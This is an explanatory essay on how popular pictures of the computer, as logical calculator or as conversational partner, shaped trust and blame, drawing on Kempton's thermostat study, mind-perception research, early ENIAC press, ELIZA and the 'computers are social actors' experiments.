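# How the popular picture of computers moved from logical machine to emotional partner, and what each picture does to trust, blame and fear

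## What is a folk theory of the computer?

A folk theory of the computer is an informal explanation of what computers are and why they behave as they do. People without expert knowledge use it to predict what a machine will do and to decide how to treat it. Few of them could state their theory, but it shows in whether they check a figure that a program gives them, whether they apologise to a voice assistant, and whom they blame when an automated decision goes wrong.

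Two of these theories recur in public talk. In one, a computer is a literal, exact and impartial calculator without feelings. In the other, it is a conversational partner that understands the people who talk to it, perhaps cares about them, and can persuade them. Journalists called computers brains from the start, and most people today still credit chatbots with far more thinking than feeling. The common account that the public moved from the calculator to the partner once chatbots such as ChatGPT arrived in late 2022 is therefore at best partly right. Assessing it requires a few concepts from anthropology, psychology and philosophy, most of them older than chatbots.

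### Folk theories and the thermostat

The anthropologist Willett Kempton defined folk theory in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), and his definition also fits computers well. He used "folk" to mean that a social group shares the theory and that its members picked it up from everyday experience or from one another. "Theory" means that it uses abstractions, which carry over to similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. Specialists instead learn their theories from scientific literature and controlled experiments.

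A mental model is narrower than a folk theory. It is the picture of a particular system that a person uses to predict what it will do. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) describe mental models as internal simulations of the outside world and add that a person can use many at once, some as general as "AI" and some as specific as "ChatGPT". For example, the belief that computers never get their sums wrong is a folk theory, while one customer's expectation that her banking app will freeze on payday is a mental model.

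Kempton chose thermostats partly because nobody has to study them at school, so people's beliefs about them come from their own reasoning or from other people. He drew on general interviews with 30 Michigan households, closer interviews with 12 people, and automatic recordings of thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses. He concluded that Americans held two theories. In the feedback theory, the furnace runs at one constant rate, and the thermostat is a switch that turns it on when the room is too cold and off when the room reaches the setting. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap or a gas burner, so a higher setting makes more heat come out per minute. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct, and the valve theory as wrong.

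The valve theory leads to predictable mistakes. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. In a cold house he might turn it far up to get warm quickly, then turn it down again. But the furnace runs no faster at a higher setting, so the house warms no sooner, and if he forgets to turn the dial back he overheats the house and pays for the extra fuel. Bill also believed that he had to keep the temperature steady himself by balancing the heat coming in against the heat escaping. People who believe this will keep adjusting the dial. In one of the New Jersey houses, somebody changed the setting at least hourly whenever the household was awake, and over two years the settings ranged from 61 to 85°F. Kempton could not interview that family, and he conceded that a domestic quarrel over the right temperature might have left the same record.

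He estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. He based this on thin evidence: his own interviews, a Welsh study of 38 houses in which 62% of residents expected a cold house to warm faster with the thermostat on full, and an unpublished survey of 43 students.

The valve theory is wrong but often works, which helps explain why people keep it. Someone who thinks of the dial as a valve correctly expects high settings to burn more fuel, and so has a reason to turn the heating down at night. One informant's husband used the feedback theory to conclude, wrongly, that reheating the house in the morning would cancel the saving. Folk theories are also hard to dislodge. Under questioning, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain his parents' furnace, but seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to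 his old habits. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats even though he had just described a complete working theory of them. A survey that asks people whether they understand computers would miss theories like his.

### Two pictures of the computer

People who hold the logical-machine picture believe that a computer follows its instructions exactly, treats everybody alike and feels nothing. They attribute errors to something outside the calculation, such as a mistyped number, a bad program or a worn-out part. Because they believe a machine has no motives, they see no point in asking whose side it is on, and they hold the programmer, the owner or the user responsible for harm. This picture also underlies the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that an output is accurate and unbiased because a machine produced it.

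People who hold the conversational-partner picture believe that a computer understands, can be moved by an appeal to feeling, and can move people in turn. They explain its errors as they would a friend's, by saying that it misunderstood, forgot, or told them what they wanted to hear. They mainly want to find out its motives, and they put some of the blame for harm on the machine itself, because they think it should have known better.

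These are ideal types, deliberately exaggerated so that real opinions can be compared with them. One person can hold both, as when an office worker accepts a spreadsheet's total unchecked but thanks a chatbot for its patience. Kempton suspected, without formal data, that most people combined the two theories of the thermostat. People seem to combine views about minds in machines in a similar way. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, point to earlier research in which what people said about a machine's mind differed from how they behaved towards it. They suggest that people may see a mind in a machine while talking to it and afterwards deny that it has one.

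### Anthropomorphism, warmth and competence

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as intentions or emotions, to something that is not human. A Michigan farmer anthropomorphized his furnace when he told Kempton, "she'll kick on and off to keep it at that temperature." From remarks like this, Kempton inferred a metaphor in which the thermostat is a little person with a switch. This metaphor is part of the feedback theory, which engineers endorse, so anthropomorphism is not necessarily a sign of ignorance. Pauketat and colleagues also distinguish anthropomorphism, which they define as intentional, from the claim that "computers are social actors" (CASA), meaning that people automatically respond to machines socially without believing they are human.

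When people treat a machine as a social being, they can judge it as they judge each other. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick write in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that people judge first whether a stranger means well and then whether he can act on his intentions. Psychologists call these dimensions warmth, which covers friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, and competence, which covers intelligence and skill. Warmth carries more weight, and it affects how people see competence. Fiske and colleagues cite experiments that Solomon Asch published in 1946, in which people saw a warm intelligent person as wise and a cold intelligent person as sly.

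In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) concluded from nine studies that people judge AI systems on both qualities. Participants saw systems as warmer when the systems' interests aligned with those of humans, and as more competent when the systems operated without human oversight. People would judge a purely logical machine as highly competent, but not as warm or cold. They do judge the warmth of a conversational partner, and a person who thinks a machine can mean well can also suspect it of meaning harm.

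### What kind of mind people see in a robot

Mind perception, or judging which mental capacities a thing has, is more basic than judging its character in terms of warmth and competence. Much of the later research on machines builds on a short study, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which used a website to survey people about 13 characters. These included a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a human fetus, a five-year-old girl, several adults, a dead woman, God and a robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents compared the characters in 78 pairs, judging, for example, whether the girl was more or less able to feel pain than the chimpanzee. About 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys covering 18 capacities and six personal judgments.

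The three psychologists then averaged the ratings for each character and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated measurements. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation. Experience, the capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, joy and five other capacities. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, covered self-control, morality, memory, planning, thought, communication and the recognition of emotion.

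Respondents placed the robot Kismet's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, but its experience at about the level of a dead person's, according to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025). The two dimensions went with different moral judgments. Respondents thought that characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience), and that characters with more experience would be more painful to harm (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). Kurt Gray, one of the three psychologists, told the Harvard Gazette in *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) that the insanity defence reflects the same habit of assessing agency after a misdeed. These results suggest that people might hold a robot like Kismet responsible for a misdeed and not much mind hurting it.

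Kismet's agency score deserves some caution. The respondents were volunteers who found the survey online and judged only one robot. According to the study's *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, they read that Kismet was "sociable", perceived social signals and delivered "his own signals" back. Communication and emotion recognition both count towards agency, so the description probably raised the score. Ladak and colleagues later asked 975 American adults to rate 14 real AI systems and 12 other entities, using questions about planning and self-control to measure agency. Every AI system scored above a hard drive and below an ant.

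The low score for feeling has held up better. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) described an ordinary but very powerful computer to a small group of participants, who rated its capacity for pain and fear at an average of 1.03 on a scale that starts at 1. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, ChatGPT's rating for pleasure and pain did not differ reliably from a rock's.

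### Three ways to predict one machine

People can also talk about a machine's thoughts without believing it has any. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained how, using the example of a chess-playing computer. He distinguished three stances an opponent might take to predict the computer's next move.

- From the **physical stance**, one treats the computer as a physical object and traces the electrical effects of the input through the circuits until a reply comes out. This would work in principle and is hopeless in practice, except for breakdowns: nothing will happen, because the machine is not plugged in.
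- From the **design stance**, one ignores the circuits and follows the program's instructions, assuming that every part does its job. The prediction fails if the machine malfunctions.
- From the **intentional stance**, one assumes that the computer has goals, such as checkmate, and information about the board, and then works out the most rational move. The prediction fails if the program plays badly.

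Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player, which doesn't require believing that the computer feels anything or "really" has beliefs. Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical, and saw no inconsistency in the same person switching stances to play against the machine, redesign it or repair it. Even a thermostat can be treated this way. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives an intentional explanation, similar to Kempton's little person, in which the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees and wanted it at 65.

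The logical-machine picture resembles Dennett's design stance, except that the person who holds it has never seen the design. The conversational-partner picture starts from his intentional stance and adds feeling and good will, which Dennett did not need to predict a chess move. So a user who says a chatbot "thinks I mean a river bank" may only be predicting its next answer. An interviewer would have to ask her more to learn whether she believes the chatbot is actually thinking.

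### How a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and its rivals, builds an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Software splits the user's message, the earlier conversation and any instructions from the company into tokens and converts them into numbers. The model is in effect an enormous formula with billions of adjustable values, and it uses those numbers to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Developers set the adjustable values by training the model. They first have it predict the next token across a vast body of text, while a training program corrects the values after each error. They then train it further by rewarding answers that human raters or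 automatic checks score highly. Many current chatbots also write out intermediate working, search the web or run other programs before they reply.

Neither picture describes a language model exactly. Its arithmetic is as exact as the logical-machine picture requires, but nobody wrote a rule for answering each question, and the model can calculate probabilities correctly and still produce a false sentence. It can also answer the same question differently on different days. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, in the psychology magazine In-Mind, contrasts such models with older rule-based systems, which follow guidelines set by their designers. The conversational-partner picture is hard to confirm because a model trained on people's letters, novels and forum posts will produce sympathetic sentences whether or not it feels anything, so those sentences cannot show whether it does.

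### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is at the task at hand. Suppose three people use a program that answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly.

| User | What the user does | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Follows the program every time | 80 |
| Ben | Follows it 80% of the time, picking at random when to reverse it | 68 |
| Clara | Follows it only when it is right | 100 |

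Ben does worst, although he accepts 80% of the answers and the program is right 80% of the time. Of the 80 answers he accepts, 64 are right, but only 4 of the 20 he reverses were wrong. He has matched his reliance, meaning how often he acts on the output, to the program's accuracy, which he should have used only to set his expectations. Anna's trust is well calibrated if she expects about 20 errors and has no better source. If she expects none, she overtrusts the program, even though her score is the same. Clara's result is an upper limit, since she would need to know the answers already to reach it.

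A real user can still beat Anna by learning which kinds of questions the program tends to get wrong. Suppose the program gets 48 of 50 routine questions right but only 32 of 50 unusual ones, for the same total of 80. A user who can answer 40 of the unusual questions unaided will score 88 if she follows the program on the routine ones and relies on her own judgment for the rest.

Either picture of the computer can lead people to trust it too much or too little. A user who believes that computers do not make mistakes, or that this one understands him, may overtrust it and accept its unusual answers. Another who believes that no machine could grasp the question, or who finds the chatbot's manner false, may undertrust it and reject its routine answers. According to In-Mind, people who overestimate a chatbot's understanding may rely on it too heavily for legal or mental-health advice, while sceptics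 may ignore useful corrections from a language-learning app.

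## What did people think computers were before chatbots?

Many Americans first read about the computer as a brain. In February 1946 the US Army and the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton machine with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, which they had developed in secret to calculate the paths of artillery shells. The mathematician Arthur Burks told the reporters he would add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button. The machine finished before they looked up. He then had it calculate the flight of a shell that would take 30 seconds to reach its target. ENIAC took 20 seconds to do this, while a person with a desk calculator needed three days. The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin described ENIAC as an electronic brain that "Thinks Faster than Einstein".

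### A brain that made no mistakes

In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) examined 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles about the machine from 1946 and 1947. She worked mostly from the headlines, because casual readers often read little else, and noted the nouns, adjectives and verbs journalists used. They called ENIAC a brain, a robot, a human, a calculator or a computer, and presented it as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. The Philadelphia Inquirer called it the "Army's New Wonder Brain", and the magazine Pathfinder called it a "Mechanical Quiz Kid". The New York Post's headline began "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet". A writer for the Los Alamos Times called it "a mathematical Frankenstein" that did in one go what would take a human brain countless days, without the human's mistakes.

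These journalists described ENIAC as both an exact logical machine and a mind, and saw no conflict between the two. They portrayed it as a brilliant but unsympathetic brain that could outthink a physicist, and nobody suggested confiding in it. So people have credited computers with thought for as long as the public has known about them, but in 1946 they did not yet see computers as conversational partners.

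Not every newspaper called the computer a brain. Martin gives examples of each kind of headline without counting them all, and her longest list, with eleven entries, is of headlines that called ENIAC a calculator or computer. One, from the New York Times, was "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". Her list of brain headlines has eight entries, and in one of them, from the Baltimore Sun, "Brain Child" refers to the inventor's idea, not the machine's intellect. Her clippings come from the papers of two computer inventors, John Mauchly and John Atanasoff, which ended up in the records of a lawsuit. She assumed that the clippings were representative.

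Martin argues that the headlines shaped what the public believed about computers for decades. Her evidence is that people in later surveys agreed with statements much like the headlines of 1946. This gives her argument some support, because hardly anyone had another source of information. Most people in the 1940s and 1950s never touched a computer, whereas Kempton's householders could experiment with their own thermostats. But a match between headlines and opinions doesn't show which caused the other. Audiences had already seen menacing machines in films such as *Metropolis* (1927), and journalists may have used a comparison that their readers would have made anyway.

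### Who said that a computer only does what it is told?

ENIAC's makers began objecting to the comparison with a brain on the first day. The War Department cautioned in the New York Journal-American, under a headline about an army "Robot Brain", that ENIAC did not replace original, creative thinking. Mauchly, one of its two inventors, told the Baltimore Sun much the same. That October he answered a high school student who had written to ask about doing algebra on a computer. He explained that a calculating machine doesn't know how to do algebra, only arithmetic, and that somebody has to work out beforehand which arithmetic it should do. He concluded that bigger and faster machines would make trained mathematicians more necessary.

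The same quarrel reached Britain a few weeks later. *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that Admiral Mountbatten foresaw a memory machine the size of a large desk that would serve as a reference library, and another machine that could play chess. He called this a "revolution of the mind". The Times of London ran a story on ENIAC under the headline "An Electronic Brain". Douglas Hartree, a physicist who had gone to Philadelphia to test the machine, immediately wrote to the editor to complain about the term. According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), he insisted that such machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators.

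In a 1949 book, Hartree quoted Ada Lovelace's notes from the 1840s on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree seems to have been the first computer pioneer of the twentieth century to acknowledge her work. People usually credit Lovelace with the maxim that a computer does only what it is told, but that blunt version is closer to Hartree's letter, which he wrote three years before he quoted her to support the idea.

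Alan Turing, the mathematician who had designed a British computer, replied to this argument in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, calling it "Lady Lovelace's objection". As the BBC's *A Point of View* explains, he took it to mean that a computer can never surprise us, and answered that computers do. Lovelace could not have imagined how fast they would run or how much they would store. His reply depends on the difference between knowing a rule and knowing everything that follows from it. Anyone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon without being able to say who will win a given game, and a programmer may write every instruction and still have to run the program to find out what it does. Turing also held that intelligent behaviour comes from learning and that machines could learn, and a programmer who instructs a machine to learn from examples has not told it what it will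 end up knowing.

So the maxim accurately describes each step but is misleading about the result. Hartree also didn't claim that computers are accurate or impartial, though the maxim is easily read that way. A machine that follows its instructions can still be inaccurate if the instructions are wrong, and it may be biased because someone chose them.

In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves traces the dispute between Hartree and Turing from 1946 to 1951. Hartree stressed the computer's speed and expected it to be useful in physics, logistics, energy and warfare. Turing thought it might surpass people in abilities they considered uniquely human. Martin lists Turing among those who tried to calm the press, because a November 1946 newspaper article attributes to him the warning that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". But Gonçalves's summary places that phrase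 in the case against Turing's hopes for machines, so the warning was more likely Hartree's.

Educated readers soon became as familiar with the denial that computers were brains as with the comparison itself. In July 1949 a columnist in The Spectator (1949) reported that EDSAC, a new computer at Cambridge, worked 15,000 times faster than the smartest brain, then reminded readers that it "is not a mechanical brain". By 1966 people often heard this maxim, according to a statement by Burton Squires that *the computer and invasion of privacy 7* (2020) reproduces. Squires called it essentially true and practically false, and compared it to saying that a car won't take you anywhere you can't walk. A car is about 15 times faster than walking, and he put the computer at a million times faster than pencil and paper.

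### Reassuring the office

Once companies began to buy computers in the 1950s, the popular image of the computer as a brain became a commercial problem. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes how the historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases about it in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee, "We don't pay you to think here, Morris!", because the firm has an electronic brain for that. In the film *Desk Set* (1957), a television network installs a computer in its research department, and the computer dismisses the researchers, the head of the network and the engineer who installed it, who was not on the payroll. The joke relies on another picture of the computer, as a machine that prints dismissal notices even when a person would see that something was wrong.

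According to Yood, the industry responded to the belief that electronic brains would destroy jobs with a full-scale publicity campaign that included testimony to Congress. The fears proved largely unfounded at first. In a 1961 study of 20 companies, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that nine of the 2,800 employees affected by the installation of a large computer lost their jobs. Yood thinks this number makes the companies look better than they were, since some moved staff elsewhere and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women they employed.

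Hartree's argument suited the manufacturers well, because a machine that only follows orders cannot scheme to take anyone's place. Yood's account concerns jobs, so it is harder to establish how much of the campaign rested on that argument, but the obedient machine does appear in the advertising. In the December 1966 issue of the trade magazine Datamation, Recognition Equipment promoted a device that read typed pages. The copywriter joked that it could not phone in sick or come back from a weekend with a hangover, and added that "an ordinary computer program tells our reader what to do". This obedience was more of a comfort to the manager who ordered the device than to the customer's keypunch operators, since the same advertisement promised that it would replace all, or almost all, of them.

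Manufacturers that wanted the public to stop calling computers brains were also inconsistent, because they went on using awe, and occasionally charm, to sell the machines. Before IBM's Mark I went on show in 1944, the company's president insisted on a stainless steel case with blinking lights to make it look futuristic. In 1961 the president of Remington Rand, a rival firm, repeated the claim that one top physicist with a large computer could outproduce 1,000 Russian engineers. In that same issue of Datamation, the Digital Equipment Corporation described its small computers as "friendly, approachable, creatively adaptable", though it was selling them to engineers, who presumably did not take the friendliness literally.

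### Two attitudes in one head

Robert S. Lee, a sociologist who studied public opinion as a consultant to IBM, examined attitudes toward computers using 3,000 personal interviews with a cross-section of Americans in May 1963. He described the results in Datamation in 1966 and published a fuller analysis in Public Opinion Quarterly in 1970. Few interviewees had ever seen a computer, and what they knew came from newspapers and from television events such as election broadcasts.

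Lee found that most people regarded the computer as a beneficial tool that helped business, science and the space programme. He also found an uneasy view of it as what he later called an "awesome thinking machine". Martin lists some of the statements that expressed this unease: that computers can think as a human being does, that there is no limit to what they can do, and that electronic brains are strange and frightening.

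Lee's most important result was that the two attitudes were independent. How useful people thought computers were did not predict how uneasy computers made them. A history in which the public gives up one picture for another assumes that the two attitudes are opposite ends of a single scale, and Lee's respondents did not fit such a scale in 1963.

Lee also recorded some common mistakes. People believed that a computer could solve any problem, and because it was known for correct arithmetic, they assumed it always gave the right answer. Decades later, researchers named this assumption the machine heuristic. People also paid little attention to the programmers, so they credited the machine with work that people had done. Lee admitted that the industry's enthusiasm might have contributed to these mistakes.

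His data suggested that people were uneasy mainly because the thought of a machine doing what only human minds had done made them feel inferior, not because they feared for their jobs. As an IBM consultant, he had reason to welcome that finding. Yood's cartoons came from the files of a company that sold office machines, so it isn't surprising that they joked about offices. The data and the cartoons may simply reflect different groups, the general public and the clerks who expected a computer on their floor.

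Among educated people, those who had least to do with computers were the most uneasy about them, while those who worked with them directly felt almost no unease. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had likewise seen little anthropomorphism among about 60 users of a shared computer at MIT, and he concluded that the anxiety would pass as machines became familiar. He may have been right, but people whom computers disturb may also avoid jobs that involve them. Lee was not sure that the pattern would hold once ordinary people met programs that could adapt and that worked in "conversational mode". He wrote this in the same year that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist.

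Lee's "awesome thinking machine" combines a belief in computers' limitless power with a belief that they think like humans. A survey for the Government of Canada (1972) shows why the two should be separated. In it, 53% of respondents felt that there was almost no limit to what computers could do, and 35% that computers could make some important decisions better than people. Only 16% credited computers with intelligence, and 14% said that computers could think the way humans can. At least in Canada, then, most of those who saw almost no limit to what computers could do cannot have believed that computers thought like humans. The researchers also noted that many women in Montreal found the computer very impersonal.

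### Repetitive work and human error

Between February and July 1975, the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing gathered opinions on 17 statements from 843 people in the United States and Germany. The answers, reported in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), come close to the picture of computers as logical machines.

| Statement | Adults: agree / disagree | Young people: agree / disagree |
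|---|---|---|
| Computers are best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks | 80% / 10% | 57% / 22% |
| A computer is a tool like a hammer or lathe | 73% / 15% | 61% / 23% |
| People make mistakes, but computers are mostly free of error | 67% / 19% | 72% / 13% |
| Computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number | 37% / 50% | 40% / 31% |

The magazine took the gap in the top row to mean that young people saw computers in much broader roles than adults did. The figures only partly support this, because agreement was 23 points lower among young people but disagreement was only 11 points higher. The rest of the difference is in the neutral answers, which about a fifth of young people and a tenth of adults chose. Many young people had no firm view of what computers were for. They were also slightly more likely than adults to blame people rather than the computer for mistakes.

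These percentages don't come from a representative national sample. The magazine printed the questionnaire as a classroom activity, *Interview* (1976), for courses on computers in society. Each student was to fill in one copy and interview an adult for another, and the class could send its totals to the editors. About a third of the respondents had some education or experience in computing, at a time when few people did. The article also gives inconsistent figures for the share of young people, which is 36% in the text but 543 out of 843, or 64%, in the table. The text's averages for the whole sample are correct only if the table's split is used.

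The editors compared some answers with a 1971 survey by the American Federation of Information Processing Societies and Time magazine, in which 54% agreed that computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number. In 1975, 37% of the adults agreed. The change may be real, but people recruited through computing classes would probably have been less worried in 1971 too.

The worry persisted elsewhere. In P. R. Morrison's 1981 survey of Australians, published in 1983, many respondents feared that computers would put people out of work and dehumanize them, and they disliked the control that computers might gain over their lives. Martin counts this among the surveys in which a significant number of people still believed in the awesome thinking machine, while Morrison thought that attitudes might have changed since Lee's study. Both could be right, because people can find a machine strange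 and frightening either for its supposed intellect or for its indifference. The surveys asked different questions in different countries, so they can't show whether one fear was replacing the other.

Around the same time, Zoltan and Chapanis questioned accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians in Baltimore. One group of answers resembled Lee's beneficial tool. Another described computers as impersonal, cold and unforgiving. People wouldn't criticize a machine such as a lathe for lacking warmth. But computers were used to send letters that refused loans or demanded payment for bills already paid, and people who dealt with computers through such letters evidently judged them somewhat as they would judge a rude official.

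### Literal machines in fiction and in the playroom

Storytellers often had a paradox defeat the literal-minded computer. In "I, Mudd", a 1967 *Star Trek* episode, androids hold Captain Kirk and a swindler named Harry Mudd prisoner. The androids depend on one of their number, Norman, to coordinate them. Kirk tells Norman that everything Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd then says that he is lying. If Mudd's statement is true, he is lying, so it is false. If it is false, he is telling the truth, which Kirk has said he never does. Norman tries to work it out, starts to smoke and shuts down.

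Gordon Dickson had used the same device in "The Monkey Wrench" (1951), a story set at a weather station on Venus. A visitor bets that he can disable the station's computer, and he wins by giving it a contradictory statement to resolve. But the computer also runs the systems that keep the men alive, and it can no longer operate them.

The plot in which someone defeats a computer with a paradox works only if the audience thinks of computers as logical machines. A person who hears "I am lying" can laugh or change the subject, but the fictional computer must finish whatever it has been given, so its opponent can use its perfect logic to beat it. A real program that runs into a contradiction will usually report an error or loop until someone stops it.

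Other writers were more interested in the computer's impartiality. In Isaac Asimov's 1975 story "The Life and Times of Multivac", reprinted in Creative Computing (1978), a computer that governs the world acts as a judge "so coldly objective and purely upright" that trials need no prosecution or defence. It convicts more fairly and punishes less crudely than human beings would, but some of the people it looks after still want to be rid of it.

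Cartoonists were already joking about the feelings of machines. The same anthology describes a 1957 Punch cartoon in which two tired engineers report on a broken computer: "I'm afraid it needs a psychiatrist." The joke works only if the reader knows that computers do not have breakdowns of that kind. But the idea of a computer with emotional troubles was already familiar enough for a general magazine to expect its readers to laugh.

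Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, watched and interviewed children who played with computers and electronic toys, and described them in *The Second Self* (1984). The psychologist Jean Piaget had found that young children decide whether a thing is alive largely by how it moves, especially whether it moves by itself. Movement couldn't settle the question for a toy that sat still and won at noughts and crosses, so the children Turkle studied argued about its psychology instead, asking whether it knew what it was doing and whether it could cheat. A child who accuses a toy of cheating is treating it as a creature with intentions, even if he then insists that it is only a machine.

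Older children tended to settle the matter by calling computers rational, and even intelligent, but reserving emotion for people. Turkle saw this as a reversal of an old definition, in which philosophers set human beings apart from animals by their reason. These children compared themselves with computers, which seemed to have plenty of reason, and decided that feeling made people special.

Turkle's evidence comes from conversations and observation, much of it among children with unusual access to computers, so it cannot show how common the view was. It does fit the low score for feeling that adults gave the robot Kismet two decades later. Her older children regarded the computer as logical and unfeeling without denying that it could think, which combined the journalists' picture of a brain with the engineers' picture of a calculator.

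## Did people ever treat computers as purely logical machines?

People may not treat computers the way they describe them in surveys and interviews. Someone can sincerely call a computer a calculator and still be polite to it, confide in it or feel pleased when it praises them. Few people could have done any of this before the 1960s, because computers did not converse. ELIZA could converse, and its users gave researchers an early look at this difference between belief and behaviour.

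### How ELIZA kept a conversation going

Users of ELIZA typed sentences on a typewriter connected to a large shared computer at MIT, and the program typed its answers on the same typewriter. Weizenbaum (1966) compared the program to a foreigner with a good ear but little English, who catches two or three words of what he hears and wants to appear interested.

If the user types "It seems that you hate me", the program looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords and finds "you". It then tries the patterns stored under that keyword, one of which is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits, so the program cuts it into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule for the reply is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where the 3 stands for the third piece. The program prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU. If the user had typed a made-up verb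 instead of "hate", the same rule would have copied it into the reply.

When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a noncommittal remark or returned to something the user had said earlier. In Weizenbaum's published conversation, the user mentions near the start that a boyfriend insisted on the visit, and much later types "Bullies." ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program was reusing an old phrase because it had no rule for the new word, though a reader may take the question for insight. The conversation seems to be genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers found early code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running again. With his published rules, the code reproduced the dialogue in all but two places.

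Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and Weizenbaum wrote that they themselves had supplied whatever knowledge and insight they saw in the program. *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, a 2024 history of the program, argues that he wanted to study how people come to mistake such a program for an intelligent one, and had not meant to build a chatbot.

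Weizenbaum wrote that once people understood a program, they would think "I could have written that" and regard it as a curiosity. But his own students, who could easily learn how ELIZA worked, were eager to talk to it, and some wanted to be alone with it. Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, recalls that he came to consider these relationships immoral because the program neither understood nor cared about the people who confided in it. Turkle, who was teaching with him at MIT in 1976, was less worried. She thought the students knew ELIZA was not like a person but had decided to talk to it as if it were, much as they might write in a diary. She later wondered whether she had underestimated their attachment.

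Neither of them counted the students who wanted privacy or recorded what they typed, so the evidence is anecdotal. Turkle's explanation is still useful. She thinks the students trusted ELIZA because they did not trust the people who would have understood them, not because they believed ELIZA understood. If she is right, people may confide in a computer because they think of it as an unfeeling machine that cannot be shocked or gossip. People who see a computer as a logical machine can therefore behave as if they believed it was a conversational partner.

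### Polite to a computer's face

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, began to study this behaviour experimentally. They took published findings about how people treat each other and reran the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. This work led to the claim that computers are social actors (CASA).

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, began by asking whether people would be polite to a computer, giving kinder answers when it asked about itself, as they do with other people. Ed Koch, a mayor of New York, liked to ask people "How am I doing?", and most would tell him he was doing well. If a newspaper's pollster called them that evening with the same question, they might be more honest.

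Twenty-two people came to the laboratory one at a time and used a NeXT computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked how much each person already knew about them. It then gave a test, marked the answers and displayed a message praising its own performance. Afterward, participants rated how well 22 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly", described the session. Half entered their ratings on the same computer, and the rest used a different one across the room.

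Participants who answered on the computer that had taught them rated it better on 20 of the 22 adjectives than those who answered on a second computer. Their ratings also varied less, as one would expect if they were all being polite. The result was similar when the experimenters replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, with people more critical on paper. Giving the computers recorded human voices did not strengthen the effect. Afterwards, every participant denied having changed an answer to be polite to a computer and said they never would.

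The participants all used computers daily and many wrote programs, so they were not beginners who misunderstood the machine. A harder objection to dismiss is that they were being polite to the programmer. Reeves and Nass answered that nobody reported thinking of a programmer, and that the people who used two computers assumed one person had programmed both, so politeness to that person should have raised the ratings given on either machine. The second answer is better, because Reeves and Nass argue throughout their book that people cannot reliably report why they respond to machines as they do, so they cannot put much weight on participants' reports that they didn't think of the programmer.

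Other experiments used the same approach. In Fogg and Nass's *Silicon sycophants* (1997), 41 people worked with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral comments. The flattered group knew the praise had nothing to do with the quality of their work, but they still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than the neutral group did. They responded much like the people who received sincere praise. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) reviews further results from the period. People who were told they were on the same team as a computer rated it more favourably. People also considered a computer with a female voice the better authority on love and relationships, and one with a male voice the better authority on computers.

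Ratings only record opinions, but Fogg and Nass measured behavior in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997). They found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one. They also found some evidence that users retaliated.

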